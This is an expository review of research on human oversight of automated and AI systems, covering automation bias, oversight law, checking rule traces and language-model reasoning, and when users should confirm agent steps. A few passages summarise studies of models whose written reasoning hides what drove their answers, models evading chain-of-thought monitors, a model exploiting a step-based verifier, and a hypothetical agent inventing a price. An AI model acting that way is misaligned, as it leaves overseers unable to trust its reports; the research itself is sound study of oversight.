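Manzey's second experiment did not support the idea that alertness falls with each correct output. Half the participants worked with the aid for 30 minutes and saw five correct diagnoses before the critical failure, while the other half worked for two hours and saw 20. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. The difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what was expected. But a fault occurred about every six minutes, so these students had far more to do than an operator who waits weeks for one. Manzey and colleagues also point out that such effects normally develop over months and years.

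The researchers did find signs of fading skill. In the last block of the first experiment, they withdrew the aids. Participants who had still been controlling the system by hand kept the oxygen level in range better than they had at the start, while those whose aid had done this for them did slightly worse than at the start. The effect was weak, but it appeared after only two hours of automated help. Diagnosis did not suffer in any group, so the decline was confined to the part of the task that participants had stopped doing.

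A reviewer who loses skill may detect as many errors as before but be less able to work out the right answers. This makes review less useful because it lowers r_w, the chance that a rejected error ends up corrected, in the formula for a reviewed step.

### What the reviewer adds

A reviewer who misses many errors can still improve the result. In Manzey's first experiment, the aid alone would have diagnosed 18 of 19 faults correctly (95%), and participants without an aid managed about 91%. Participants with an aid reached as much as 98%, which was better than either alone (complementarity), because 24 of the 42 (57%) did not follow the wrong diagnosis and hardly anyone overruled a correct one. In Skitka's simulation, participants lost nearly as many correct answers as they gained by correcting the aid, so they did almost no better than the aid alone.

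Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for a general pattern across experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these provided 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. The researchers expressed each effect size as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Their statistical model accounted for the dependence between results from the same experiment.

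On average, people did considerably better with AI than without it (g = 0.64). But people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Both patterns appeared in one experiment in the collection, with the same interface and the same AI accuracy. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%.

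Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A more accurate machine is also harder for a reviewer to improve on.

The type of task also mattered. There was a loss on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27) and a gain on tasks that involved creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two types of task was significant. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

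In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results apply fairly directly to final review but provide little evidence about review of intermediate steps. About 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better partner came from something other than sampling error, so −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular system. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured studies in which AI improved on people alone, which may inflate the 0.64. Using the better of two measured averages as the baseline also slightly favours the baseline when the two are close, because chance helps determine which is higher. All the experiments predate the AI models of 2024 to 2026. If newer models outperform people at more tasks, more reviewers will be in the situation where the experiments showed a loss.

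Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions with 40 minor errors and two grave ones, and a grave error does as much harm as 50 minor ones. A reviewer prevents one of the grave errors, corrects none of the minor ones and turns ten correct decisions into minor errors. Accuracy falls from 95.8% to 94.9%, but the total harm falls from the equivalent of 140 minor errors to 100. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may be worth including for this reason.

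That defence assumes that reviewers catch the worst errors. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this assumption with 292 students at ETH Zurich, and summarise the results in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs). The students used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers chose human estimates that were almost identical to the model's, and told the students that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

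When students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% of them chose the model. When they could adjust it, this rose by seven percentage points. Their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, although the loss was not statistically significant for the model's estimates. More worryingly, students were less likely to adjust estimates that were far off than estimates that were nearly right, and when they did adjust the bad ones, they made smaller changes. A short profile may not contain enough information to show that an estimate is far off.

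### What the law expects of reviewers

In that experiment, the power to overrule an algorithm made people more willing to use it, although they used the power badly. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that human oversight has a similar effect on governments. He examined 41 policy documents: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight sets of guidance, and ten documents about two disputed American risk assessment tools. Some, such as the European Union's data protection regulation, restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that rely on facial recognition.

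Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, they rely on oversight that most research suggests people cannot reliably perform. Second, they make bad algorithms easier to adopt, because an agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the official who checks it. The agency can then blame that official when something goes wrong, which puts the official in the double bind that Woods described for users of expert systems.

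The experiments support Green's word "reliably" but not a stronger claim. More than half of Manzey's aided participants did not follow the first wrong diagnosis. Reviewers who catch errors at that rate may make a good system a little better, but they are a weak reason to adopt a system that would be unacceptable without them.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the purpose of this oversight as reducing the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Under the text adopted in 2024, providers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two people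 to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

A second experiment in Skitka's report, using the same cockpit simulation, is relevant to some of these demands. All 144 students had the aid. Some worked alone and others in pairs, and some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. In training, some students learned that they could check the instructions, others that they must, and others that people tend to make errors of omission and commission, along with how to avoid them.

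The training about typical errors had a significant effect, but the reminder to verify and the second person did not. The training reduced the number of false instructions that students obeyed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but it did not help them notice events that the aid had overlooked. Awareness of automation bias therefore seems worth requiring, though trained students still obeyed more than two in five false instructions. Both members of a pair watched the same display, and one of them also had multiplication problems to solve, so the result for pairs is weak evidence about two people who verify a match separately.

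Green's alternative is institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the proposed form of human oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer. The agency would publish its justification and could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. This places the burden of proof on the agency, which is appropriate when results vary as much as they do in the meta-analysis. Evidence is also needed on whether public review would stop bad algorithms more dependably than individual officials do.

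### Conditions for effective review

Other researchers accept much of this criticism but conclude that oversight needs better conditions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call the research results mixed and point to cases in which operators did find a machine's errors. They argue that a person can reduce the risks of a system effectively if, and only if, she has

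- causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would avert it
- self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep her attention on the task
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

In their view the first three together make a person morally responsible, so they summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. So if a reviewer has no real power or cannot know what is going on, she is not effective, and her employer would also be wrong to blame her for the result.

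The list is more useful for diagnosing a failure than for predicting one. Skitka's students could press any button, had perfect instruments and knew that the aid made mistakes, which seems to satisfy the conditions of power and access. They failed because their attention was elsewhere or because they deferred to the aid. One could classify this afterwards as too little self-control or knowledge, but it would have been hard to identify in advance by inspecting the workplace, and only measuring the students' detection rate would have revealed it.

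Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for a reviewer. In handover, the reviewer takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, she identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, she corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, up to the point of complementarity, where she and the system together do better than either would alone. A reviewer who rejects nearly everything would achieve error detection but not synergy, because she would also reject correct outputs.

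They also divide oversight among people who see the system at different levels. With a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist can correct one patient's report. A developer who monitors thousands of reports can notice that the program's accuracy is drifting and retrain it, and a compliance officer can insist on retraining. Some failures, such as a higher error rate for one group of patients, show up only across many reports. This division comes close to Green's position because it no longer relies on the person who checks individual outputs for all the protection.

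### Testing the repairs

Letting people experience the machine's failures is the remedy with the clearest experimental support here. In Manzey's second experiment, half the participants saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of those 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. The first group also checked more in between, opening 97% of the necessary readings compared with 92%. Their trust in the aid recovered only after about 20 correct diagnoses, and even then they kept checking more thoroughly.

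The numbers are small, and the two failures were at most about two hours apart. Manzey and colleagues did not test whether the benefit lasts for months or carries over to an unfamiliar kind of error. Still, experiencing one failure directly seems to have helped more than a warning, since the researchers had warned every participant that the aid could be wrong.

An employer could arrange such experiences by planting errors among a machine's outputs and removing any that the reviewer misses. This would also measure the detection rate. Without planted errors, an organisation may not know how many mistakes its reviewers have let through. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, explains how such a measurement can mislead. Let b be the chance that the machine makes an error in a given case, and t the chance that the reviewer misses that error. The share of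 all cases in which an error gets through is

average b × average t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for the reviewer. Suppose half of all cases are easy. The machine errs in 2% of the easy cases, and the reviewer misses 10% of those errors. It errs in 18% of the hard cases, and she misses 50% of those errors. If errors were planted evenly across all cases, she would miss 30% of them. But she misses 46% of the machine's real errors, because most of them are in the hard cases. Planted errors should therefore resemble the machine's real ones, or they will make the reviewer look more reliable than she is. Ghanem proposes the ratio of the two overall miss rates, here about 1.5, as a measure of how far reviewer and machine fail together. He adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming her own view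 is no longer independent of it.

Reviewers also need time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI model had graded 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the model's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops collected opinions and did not measure how many grading errors each approach would find.

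More time does not guarantee more attention. Manzey's participants spent longer on the readings when they caught the error, but they may have slowed down because they had already noticed a contradiction. Making each check easier may help more. Participants completed 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults, but 91% for the most complex ones, which they could confirm only by intervening in the system. Those with the most automated aid were the most likely to skip the intervention.

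Reviewers need real authority to overrule the machine, but a lack of authority cannot explain these results. Participants in all the experiments by Skitka and by Manzey were free to ignore the aid, and many still made errors by following it. Mosier and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but the researchers made that comparison after the fact, so it may only show that careful pilots also feel responsible for their work.

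## Reviewing the machine's reasoning step by step

In most of these experiments, reviewers judged a finished recommendation. Many programs can also show how they reached a recommendation, so a person can check each intermediate conclusion before anyone acts on it. An error caught then has done no harm and takes only time to correct. But a reviewer who judges steps poorly makes the result worse, as the ten-step calculation showed, so how much it helps to see the steps depends on what reviewers need to know to judge them and how well they judge them.

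### A false premise in a rule trace

Early expert systems could print a rule trace, which is a list of the readings and rules behind a conclusion. The trace below is an invention, based on a type of nuclear power incident that Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) analyse in *Behind Human Error*. In the plants concerned, radioactive water from the reactor flows through tubes in a steam generator and heats separate, clean water, which turns to steam. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam side. An expert system is helping the operators find out what has gone wrong:

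1. Reading: pressure and water level in the reactor's cooling circuit are falling.
2. Rule: if both are falling, the circuit is leaking. Conclusion: the circuit is leaking.
3. Reading: the radiation monitors on the steam side read normal.
4. Rule: if these monitors read normal, no reactor water is entering the steam side. Conclusion: the steam generator tubes are intact.
5. Rule: if the circuit is leaking and the tubes are intact, a pipe has broken elsewhere. Conclusion: a pipe has broken elsewhere.

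Each conclusion follows from the lines above it, and both readings match the instruments. But a tube has broken. The plant lost electric power just beforehand, which stopped the flow of air and water that carries radiation to the monitors. The monitors would now read normal whatever was happening in the steam generator, so the rule in line 4 is false.

To catch this, the operator who reviews the trace must know that the monitors depend on that flow, which depends on electric power. She must also connect the power cut, which she may be treating as a separate problem, with a reading that looks normal. The trace contains none of this information. She then needs other evidence about the tubes. An abnormally high water level in one steam generator would point to a break, but Woods and colleagues note that this sign takes time to appear and that busy operators may miss or misread it. In real tube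 ruptures and in simulated ones with experienced crews, diagnosis took much longer when the radiation signal was missing.

Approving the trace line by line would not help her much. She would rightly approve lines 1 to 3, and line 4 looks no more doubtful than they do. Redoing the logic would not help either, because it is sound.

### Knowing how the program works

An operator who knows that the program treats every reading as accurate might also catch the error, because she has a reason to doubt line 4 as soon as the power fails.

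Lehner and Zirk studied this kind of knowledge in *Cognitive Factors in User/Expert System Interaction* (1987), and their experiment is the source of the dramatic improvement that Lehner and colleagues reported. Lehner and colleagues summarize the experiment in one sentence, without numbers, and do not specify whether users with this knowledge rejected more bad advice or improved their results in another way, such as by giving the program better data.

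An experiment that did not involve an expert system suggests why such understanding helps. Smith and Goodman (1984), whose work Woods and colleagues describe, had people assemble an electrical circuit from written instructions. People made more mistakes when the instructions only listed the steps than when they also related the steps to the device's structure and function. A rule trace also lists steps, and it usually omits the reasons its rules hold, which a reviewer needs in order to tell when a rule stops applying.

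### Passive and active users

A user can see every step and still leave all the reasoning to the machine. Roth, Bennett and Woods examined this problem in *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine* (1987), a study of technicians who used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The program determined what to observe or measure, and the technician supplied the result.

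*Behind Human Error*, which Woods co-wrote seven years later, describes this arrangement as very brittle when complications arise. Some situations were new to the program or involved special conditions, technicians could follow an instruction incorrectly, and the program could contain bugs. To recover, the technician had to know the equipment and take an active part in the diagnosis. The later account gives no success rates for active and passive technicians.

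In the nuclear example, a passive operator types "normal" when the program asks for the radiation reading. Her answer is accurate and becomes line 3. An active operator has her own list of possible causes, including a broken tube, and checks the water levels whether or not the program asks about them. Step-by-step review doesn't make a passive operator active. If the program chooses every question and the operator only approves what comes next, she can approve all five lines without considering another cause.

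Idaszak and Hulin (1989) compared active and passive operators in a simulation with 112 participants. Communication tended to help the active operators and hurt the passive ones. A tendency in one simulation is weak evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that more information always helps someone who is only watching.

A user who notices a bad step must also work out what to do instead. Studies of nuclear operators who worked from written instructions found two kinds of failure. Some operators kept following the instructions when the situation called for something else. Others recognised that the instructions did not fit but adapted them badly, for example by overlooking a side effect. Better error detection would help only the first group. Woods and colleagues add that a user who rightly distrusts the machine but fails to solve the problem herself may still be blamed. This gives her another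 reason to go along with line 4.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Most of today's AI models have no list of rules to print, so designers have tried other explanations, such as highlighting the words that most influenced a classification or writing a short rationale. A useful explanation should help people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, a behavior researchers call appropriate reliance.

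Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. They were helped by an AI model about as accurate as people, so each had a fair chance of correcting the other. Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. In some of the tests, people and the model together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to the gain. They made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, even when human experts had written the explanations.

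Written rationales had a similar effect in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), a field experiment in which 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked without AI, some received pass-or-fail recommendations from an AI model, and some received such recommendations with written rationales. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the recommendation about 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. On more objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts.

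Greater deference is harmful only if the advice is bad or the person would have improved on it. A later version of the paper therefore compared the screening decisions with in-depth expert assessments. Evaluators with AI made better decisions than those without it, but adding rationales did not improve the decisions further. Evaluators whose mouse movements suggested closer engagement with the AI's subjective reasons for rejection overruled the AI more often. Careful reading may protect people from a persuasive rationale, or people who already disagreed may have spent longer looking for its flaws.

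*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. The interventions tested had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six. Not all the interventions were explanations, and the count ignores the size of the studies. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so the review gives little information about specialists who check a machine in their own field. Still, its results fit Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that explanations made no significant difference on average.

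### The cost of checking an explanation

An average effect near zero may combine explanations that help with others that do not. Fok and Weld (2024) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. Most explanations in the experiments did not make this possible. If a model classifies a beer review as positive and highlights "rich" and "smooth", the reader learns which words influenced the classification but still has to read the review to find out whether the writer liked the beer.

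Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) built experiments around a task in which the AI's answers can be easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The AI named an exit, and for some participants it also drew the path. Anyone can check a drawn path by following it and seeing whether it crosses a wall, which in a large maze is much faster than searching for a way out.

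The drawn path reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but made little difference in easy ones, where participants could quickly find the exit themselves. The researchers also varied how hard the explanation was to check and how much money participants could earn by being right. They concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and that many earlier explanations failed because they did not make checking much easier.

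If effort is what stops people from checking, rather than trust in any answer that comes with reasons, an easier check should help, and so should a larger reward for accuracy. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because a path that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right. A rationale for rejecting a health project offers no such proof, however easy it is to read. The Harvard evaluators may have found the rationales so easy to read that they felt they had checked the recommendation.

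### People who check a language model's reasoning

Language models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, a method known as chain-of-thought reasoning. The result resembles a rule trace in ordinary language. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that widely used products often hide these steps and that general users therefore lack established ways of checking them. Eight of the nine experienced users it surveyed said they reviewed reasoning sometimes or often. The study selected them for their familiarity with such models, so the figure does not describe ordinary users.

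*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people find errors in such steps. The study used grade-school mathematics problems with solutions of four to seven steps. One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. Most solutions contained one planted error, such as a wrong unit conversion, a missing step or an invented fact.

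Each of 125 undergraduates reviewed ten solutions in one of four formats. The baseline was plain text, and the other three formats put the problem and a summary of its key numbers beside the solution, with each quantity in the same colour in both places. One of the three showed the solution as text that appeared one step at a time, another as lines of simplified program code, and the third as a graph with arrows from each quantity to the next. Participants judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, identified the faulty step.

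| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a participant who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90% in the first column of results, more than the average in any group. The share of faulty steps located is a better measure, because guessing among four to seven steps would be right only 14% to 25% of the time. On that measure, each of the three new formats did significantly better than plain text. The differences in time between plain text and the other formats were not significant. The paper prints the same overall test statistic for accuracy, location and time, probably because of a copying error,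 but its comparisons between individual formats do not have this problem.

The three new formats did not differ significantly from one another. The code format, which did not reveal its lines one by one, did about as well as the text that appeared one step at a time. So the gain may have come from what all three formats showed beside the solution: the problem, its key numbers and the matching colours. These make it easier to compare a step with the facts it depends on. That would be a reason to improve how a program displays its reasoning, but not to make people stop at every step.

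Zhou and colleagues could learn little about how often people reject correct solutions, because each participant saw only one correct solution. False rejections matter more in ordinary use, where most steps are correct. The study also had no group that solved the problems without the model's solution. All the participants had taken a mathematics course beyond high school and could presumably have done the arithmetic themselves, perhaps in little more than a minute. The experiment therefore shows that some displays are easier to check than others, but not that checking a solution was better than solving the problem from scratch.

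Some errors are harder to see in any format. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people and six AI models could find flaws in reasoning about images. The researchers altered chains of reasoning so that they contained a contradiction, described something that was not in the image, or left out something important. Omissions were the hardest for both people and models to detect. A reader can point to a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but to catch an omission she has to notice what is absent. The study also found that people tended to trust flawed reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion, and that a confident tone made them less likely to notice errors.

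The error in the nuclear trace is such an omission. The rule in line 4 should have included the condition that the monitors are receiving air and water. The AI models had the same weakness as people, so a second program reviewing the first one's reasoning could easily miss the same condition.

### Whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer

A rule trace records the computation, because the expert system reached its conclusion by applying the rules in the trace. A language model's written reasoning is text that the model generated before its answer, and the answer may depend on things the text leaves out. Researchers call the text faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

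In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' written reasoning reflects what influenced their answers. They pushed models towards wrong answers, either by making A the correct option in every worked example or by having the user suggest an answer. Across 13 tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The written reasoning gave other arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion.

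In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They added hints to questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

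These tests used questions that the models could answer without writing much down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) examines tasks so difficult that the model needs the written steps to reach the answer. On those tasks, models were much less able to keep the relevant reasoning out of the text. The written steps of a long calculation are therefore better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a few sentences supporting a quick judgment.

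How much unfaithful reasoning text matters depends on what the reviewer wants from it. If every step of a mathematical proof is valid, the conclusion is true regardless of how the model found it. But suppose a model recommends rejecting a job applicant and writes that he lacks management experience. The reviewer can confirm that he lacks it, but the recommendation may still depend on his age or surname. A lack of management experience doesn't by itself require rejection, so confirming it doesn't show what caused the recommendation. To find the cause, she could change the surname and see whether the recommendation changes, or compare the model's decisions across many applicants. She can do both without reading the model's reasoning, because they test its behaviour.

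### Step labels for training

In process supervision, people also label reasoning steps as right or wrong, but developers use the labels to train the model or a verifier, which is a second model that scores solutions. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared this with training on final answers. Both methods gave similar shares of correct answers, but keeping faulty reasoning out of solutions with correct answers required feedback on steps or a verifier that imitated it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used about 800,000 step labels to train a verifier. It picked a correct solution from many attempts for 78.2% of a set of competition problems, compared with 72.4% for a verifier trained on final answers. Later researchers produced step labels automatically, for instance by having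 a model continue from a given step many times and counting how often it reached the right answer. DeepSeek's researchers tried step-based rewards for R1 (2025) but gave them up because steps were hard to define and judge, and the model could learn to exploit the verifier. They relied mainly on rewards for correct final answers.

None of this shows that a person who reviews steps during live use improves the result. The people who label steps do so before the model is in use, without holding up a decision. Training can average out many of their mistakes across hundreds of thousands of labels, whereas a live reviewer's mistake goes straight into the answer. The verifier also chooses among many finished solutions, while a live reviewer usually has only one and must repair it if she rejects it. Finally, a trained verifier applies the same standard to every solution, but people's standards shift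 as they tire.

### When visible steps help

Visible steps are most likely to help when the reviewer can check each one more cheaply than she could solve the problem afresh. This condition is necessary if she means to check everything, but it is not sufficient, because the checks add up. Suppose there are n steps, each check takes time c, she rejects the reasoning with probability R, and a repair takes time T. Reviewing every step takes less time than solving the problem, which takes time S, only if

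n × c + R × T < S

Suppose an operator could diagnose the plant herself in ten minutes. Checking each of the trace's five lines takes her one minute, and she rejects one trace in five, which then takes eight minutes to repair. Review saves time because it takes her 5 + 1.6 = 6.6 minutes on average. If each check took two and a half minutes, still only a quarter of the time needed for a fresh diagnosis, the average would be 14.1 minutes. She would then do better to make her own diagnosis, which would also be less likely to repeat the program's omission.

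A reviewer can easily check a step when something outside the reasoning can confirm or refute it, such as a calculator, a source passage or a gauge. The claim that a project "has limited potential for growth" can't be checked this way. She can decide whether it sounds reasonable, but to judge it carefully, she would have to assess the project herself.

Designers can also make omissions easier to find. The program could print the conditions of its rules along with their conclusions, so that line 4 would carry the note "assumes that the monitors have power; not checked". The operator could then check the power supply without having to notice the omission herself. But designers can print only the conditions they have thought of, so the operator still needs her own knowledge of the plant to find the rest.

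## Approving each action in a multi-step task

An AI agent edits files, sends messages and pays for things, so many of its steps take effect at once, unlike the lines of a written diagnosis. Anyone who wants to review these steps has to decide where the agent must stop for a person, and whether it stops before or after acting.

### Four places to stop

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save her family money, and to buy them if so. The agent first writes a plan: look up the ticket prices, look up the pass prices, compare them for four visits, and buy the passes if they are cheaper. It then carries out the plan one action at a time, reading each web page before it chooses the next click. The user can approve, correct or send back its work in several places:

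- The plan: she reads it and edits it before the agent does anything.
- Every action: the agent waits for her before each click, calculation and payment.
- Selected actions: the agent browses freely but stops before it pays.
- The end result: she reads the answer and the receipt.

Some products combine several kinds of oversight. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studies Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser at any time, approve actions that cannot be undone, and read a summary of the process with the final answer.

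Each kind of review misses some errors. If the plan leaves out that small children get in free, the user can add this before the agent wastes any work. But if the agent later can't find the price for older children and makes one up, reviewing the plan could not have caught the error. A user who approves every action might catch the invented price, but she may see it only as one input to a calculation she is asked to approve. The final result is a plausible saving in dollars, which gives her no sign that the price was invented.

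The timing of the review also matters. A person who sees an action before the agent carries it out can prevent harm, but she is judging a description. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common error in its trials of commercial agents was a mismatch between the described action and the actual one. In one hotel booking, the agent's activity list recorded a click on July 4, while the screenshot showed July 9. A user who had correctly approved "click July 4" would still have got the wrong booking.

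### Taking part in the plan and in the execution

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examined what happens when users take part in an agent's planning or execution. Its 248 participants worked with an agent on six everyday tasks with different levels of risk, such as planning a trip, booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulated environment.

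Users repaired imperfect plans and fixed errors during execution, which improved the results. But taking part did not help them judge when to trust the outcome. He et al. suspect that people trusted the agent when it was wrong because its plans seemed plausible. Taking part also placed a high mental load on users and made them less confident in their decisions.

In some tasks, users made the plan worse. The formula for a reviewed step allows for this, since a user reviewing a good plan has few errors to fix and many chances to introduce new ones. He et al. therefore advise against involving users in the same way every time and suggest fitting their involvement to the task and the user. That is sensible, but it requires someone to know beforehand which plans are good.

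### Scheduling the confirmations

Zhou and colleagues treated the choice of stopping points as a problem of saving time. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for five tasks, including shopping, processing invoices and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said that having to check every step would be worse than doing the task alone.

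Most participants handled errors the same way. They checked whether the final screen looked right and, if it did not, went through the steps from the beginning to find the problem. They then told the agent how to correct the first wrong step and waited while it redid everything from there.

The mathematical model follows this sequence. Its inputs are the number of steps, the chance that the agent gets each one right, and the time needed for each part of the sequence. Suppose the user last confirmed the work after step i and will next confirm it after step j. The expected time from i to the end of the task is the sum of

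- the time to confirm the work at j
- the chance that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right, times the expected time from j to the end
- for each step m in that interval, the chance that the first error is at m, times the cost of that error: inspecting steps i + 1 to m, explaining the correction, redoing steps m to j, and then finishing the task from m − 1.

A program works backwards from the last step and picks the next confirmation point that gives the lowest total at each stage.

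Suppose an agent gets each step right 80% of the time. The user needs 10 seconds to confirm a result and 5 seconds to inspect a step, and the agent needs 20 seconds to redo a step. The comparison between schedules leaves out the agent's first run, which takes equally long under all of them, and the time to explain corrections, because each error needs one explanation under any schedule.

If one step remains, the user confirms it, and one time in five she has to inspect it, wait for the agent to redo it and confirm again. The expected time x is therefore

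x = 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 20 + x)

which gives 18.75 seconds. Two steps confirmed separately take twice that, 37.5 seconds. If she confirms only after the second step, the expected time y is

y = 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 40 + y) + 0.16 × (10 + 20 + 18.75)

The middle term covers an error in the first step, after which the agent redoes both steps and she starts again. The last term covers an error in the second step alone. The result is 33.5 seconds, so it is better to let the agent take two steps at a time. The same calculation for a task of four steps gives these expected times in seconds:

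| When the user confirms | Each step right 80% of the time | Each step right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 75 | 47 |
| After steps 2 and 4 | 67 | 30 |
| Only at the end | 80 | 25 |

With the weaker agent, one confirmation halfway takes less time than confirming every step or only at the end. With the better agent, confirming only at the end is fastest, and confirming every step takes nearly twice as long. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a 16-step image-editing task. The best schedule had a confirmation after nearly every step when the agent's accuracy per step was 70% or lower, and a single one at the end when it was 99%. When some steps were more error-prone, the confirmations clustered around those steps.

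The model assumes that the user recognises every bad result, finds the first bad step and never rejects a good one. This assumption makes the estimated times too low. It also hides the effect of missed errors, because once the user confirms a result, the model treats all earlier steps as correct and starts later diagnosis from that point. If she has overlooked an error in those steps, nobody will look for it there again. Even in the small first study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they saw that something had gone wrong but missed where it began, because they expected the agent to correct itself.

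### Confirming midway or at the end

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and Overcooked, once with the model's confirmation points and once with a single confirmation at the end. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, with an assumed accuracy of 87.5% to 93% per step. The researchers planted an error in all but one of each person's trials.

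Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate confirmation and 265 seconds with confirmation at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Intermediate confirmation saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but tasks with late errors took 4.5% longer because participants had found no errors at the earlier confirmations. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred intermediate confirmation.

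Most of the time saved was waiting time. Waiting for the agent took up 78% of the average task, while diagnosis took about 22 seconds. Intermediate confirmation cut diagnosis time by 17% and time spent redoing steps by 22%, but increased total confirmation time. The model weights a second of waiting the same as a second of checking, which is fair if the user sits and watches. Someone who answers her email while the agent works gains less from a shorter wait and has to stop more often to confirm steps.

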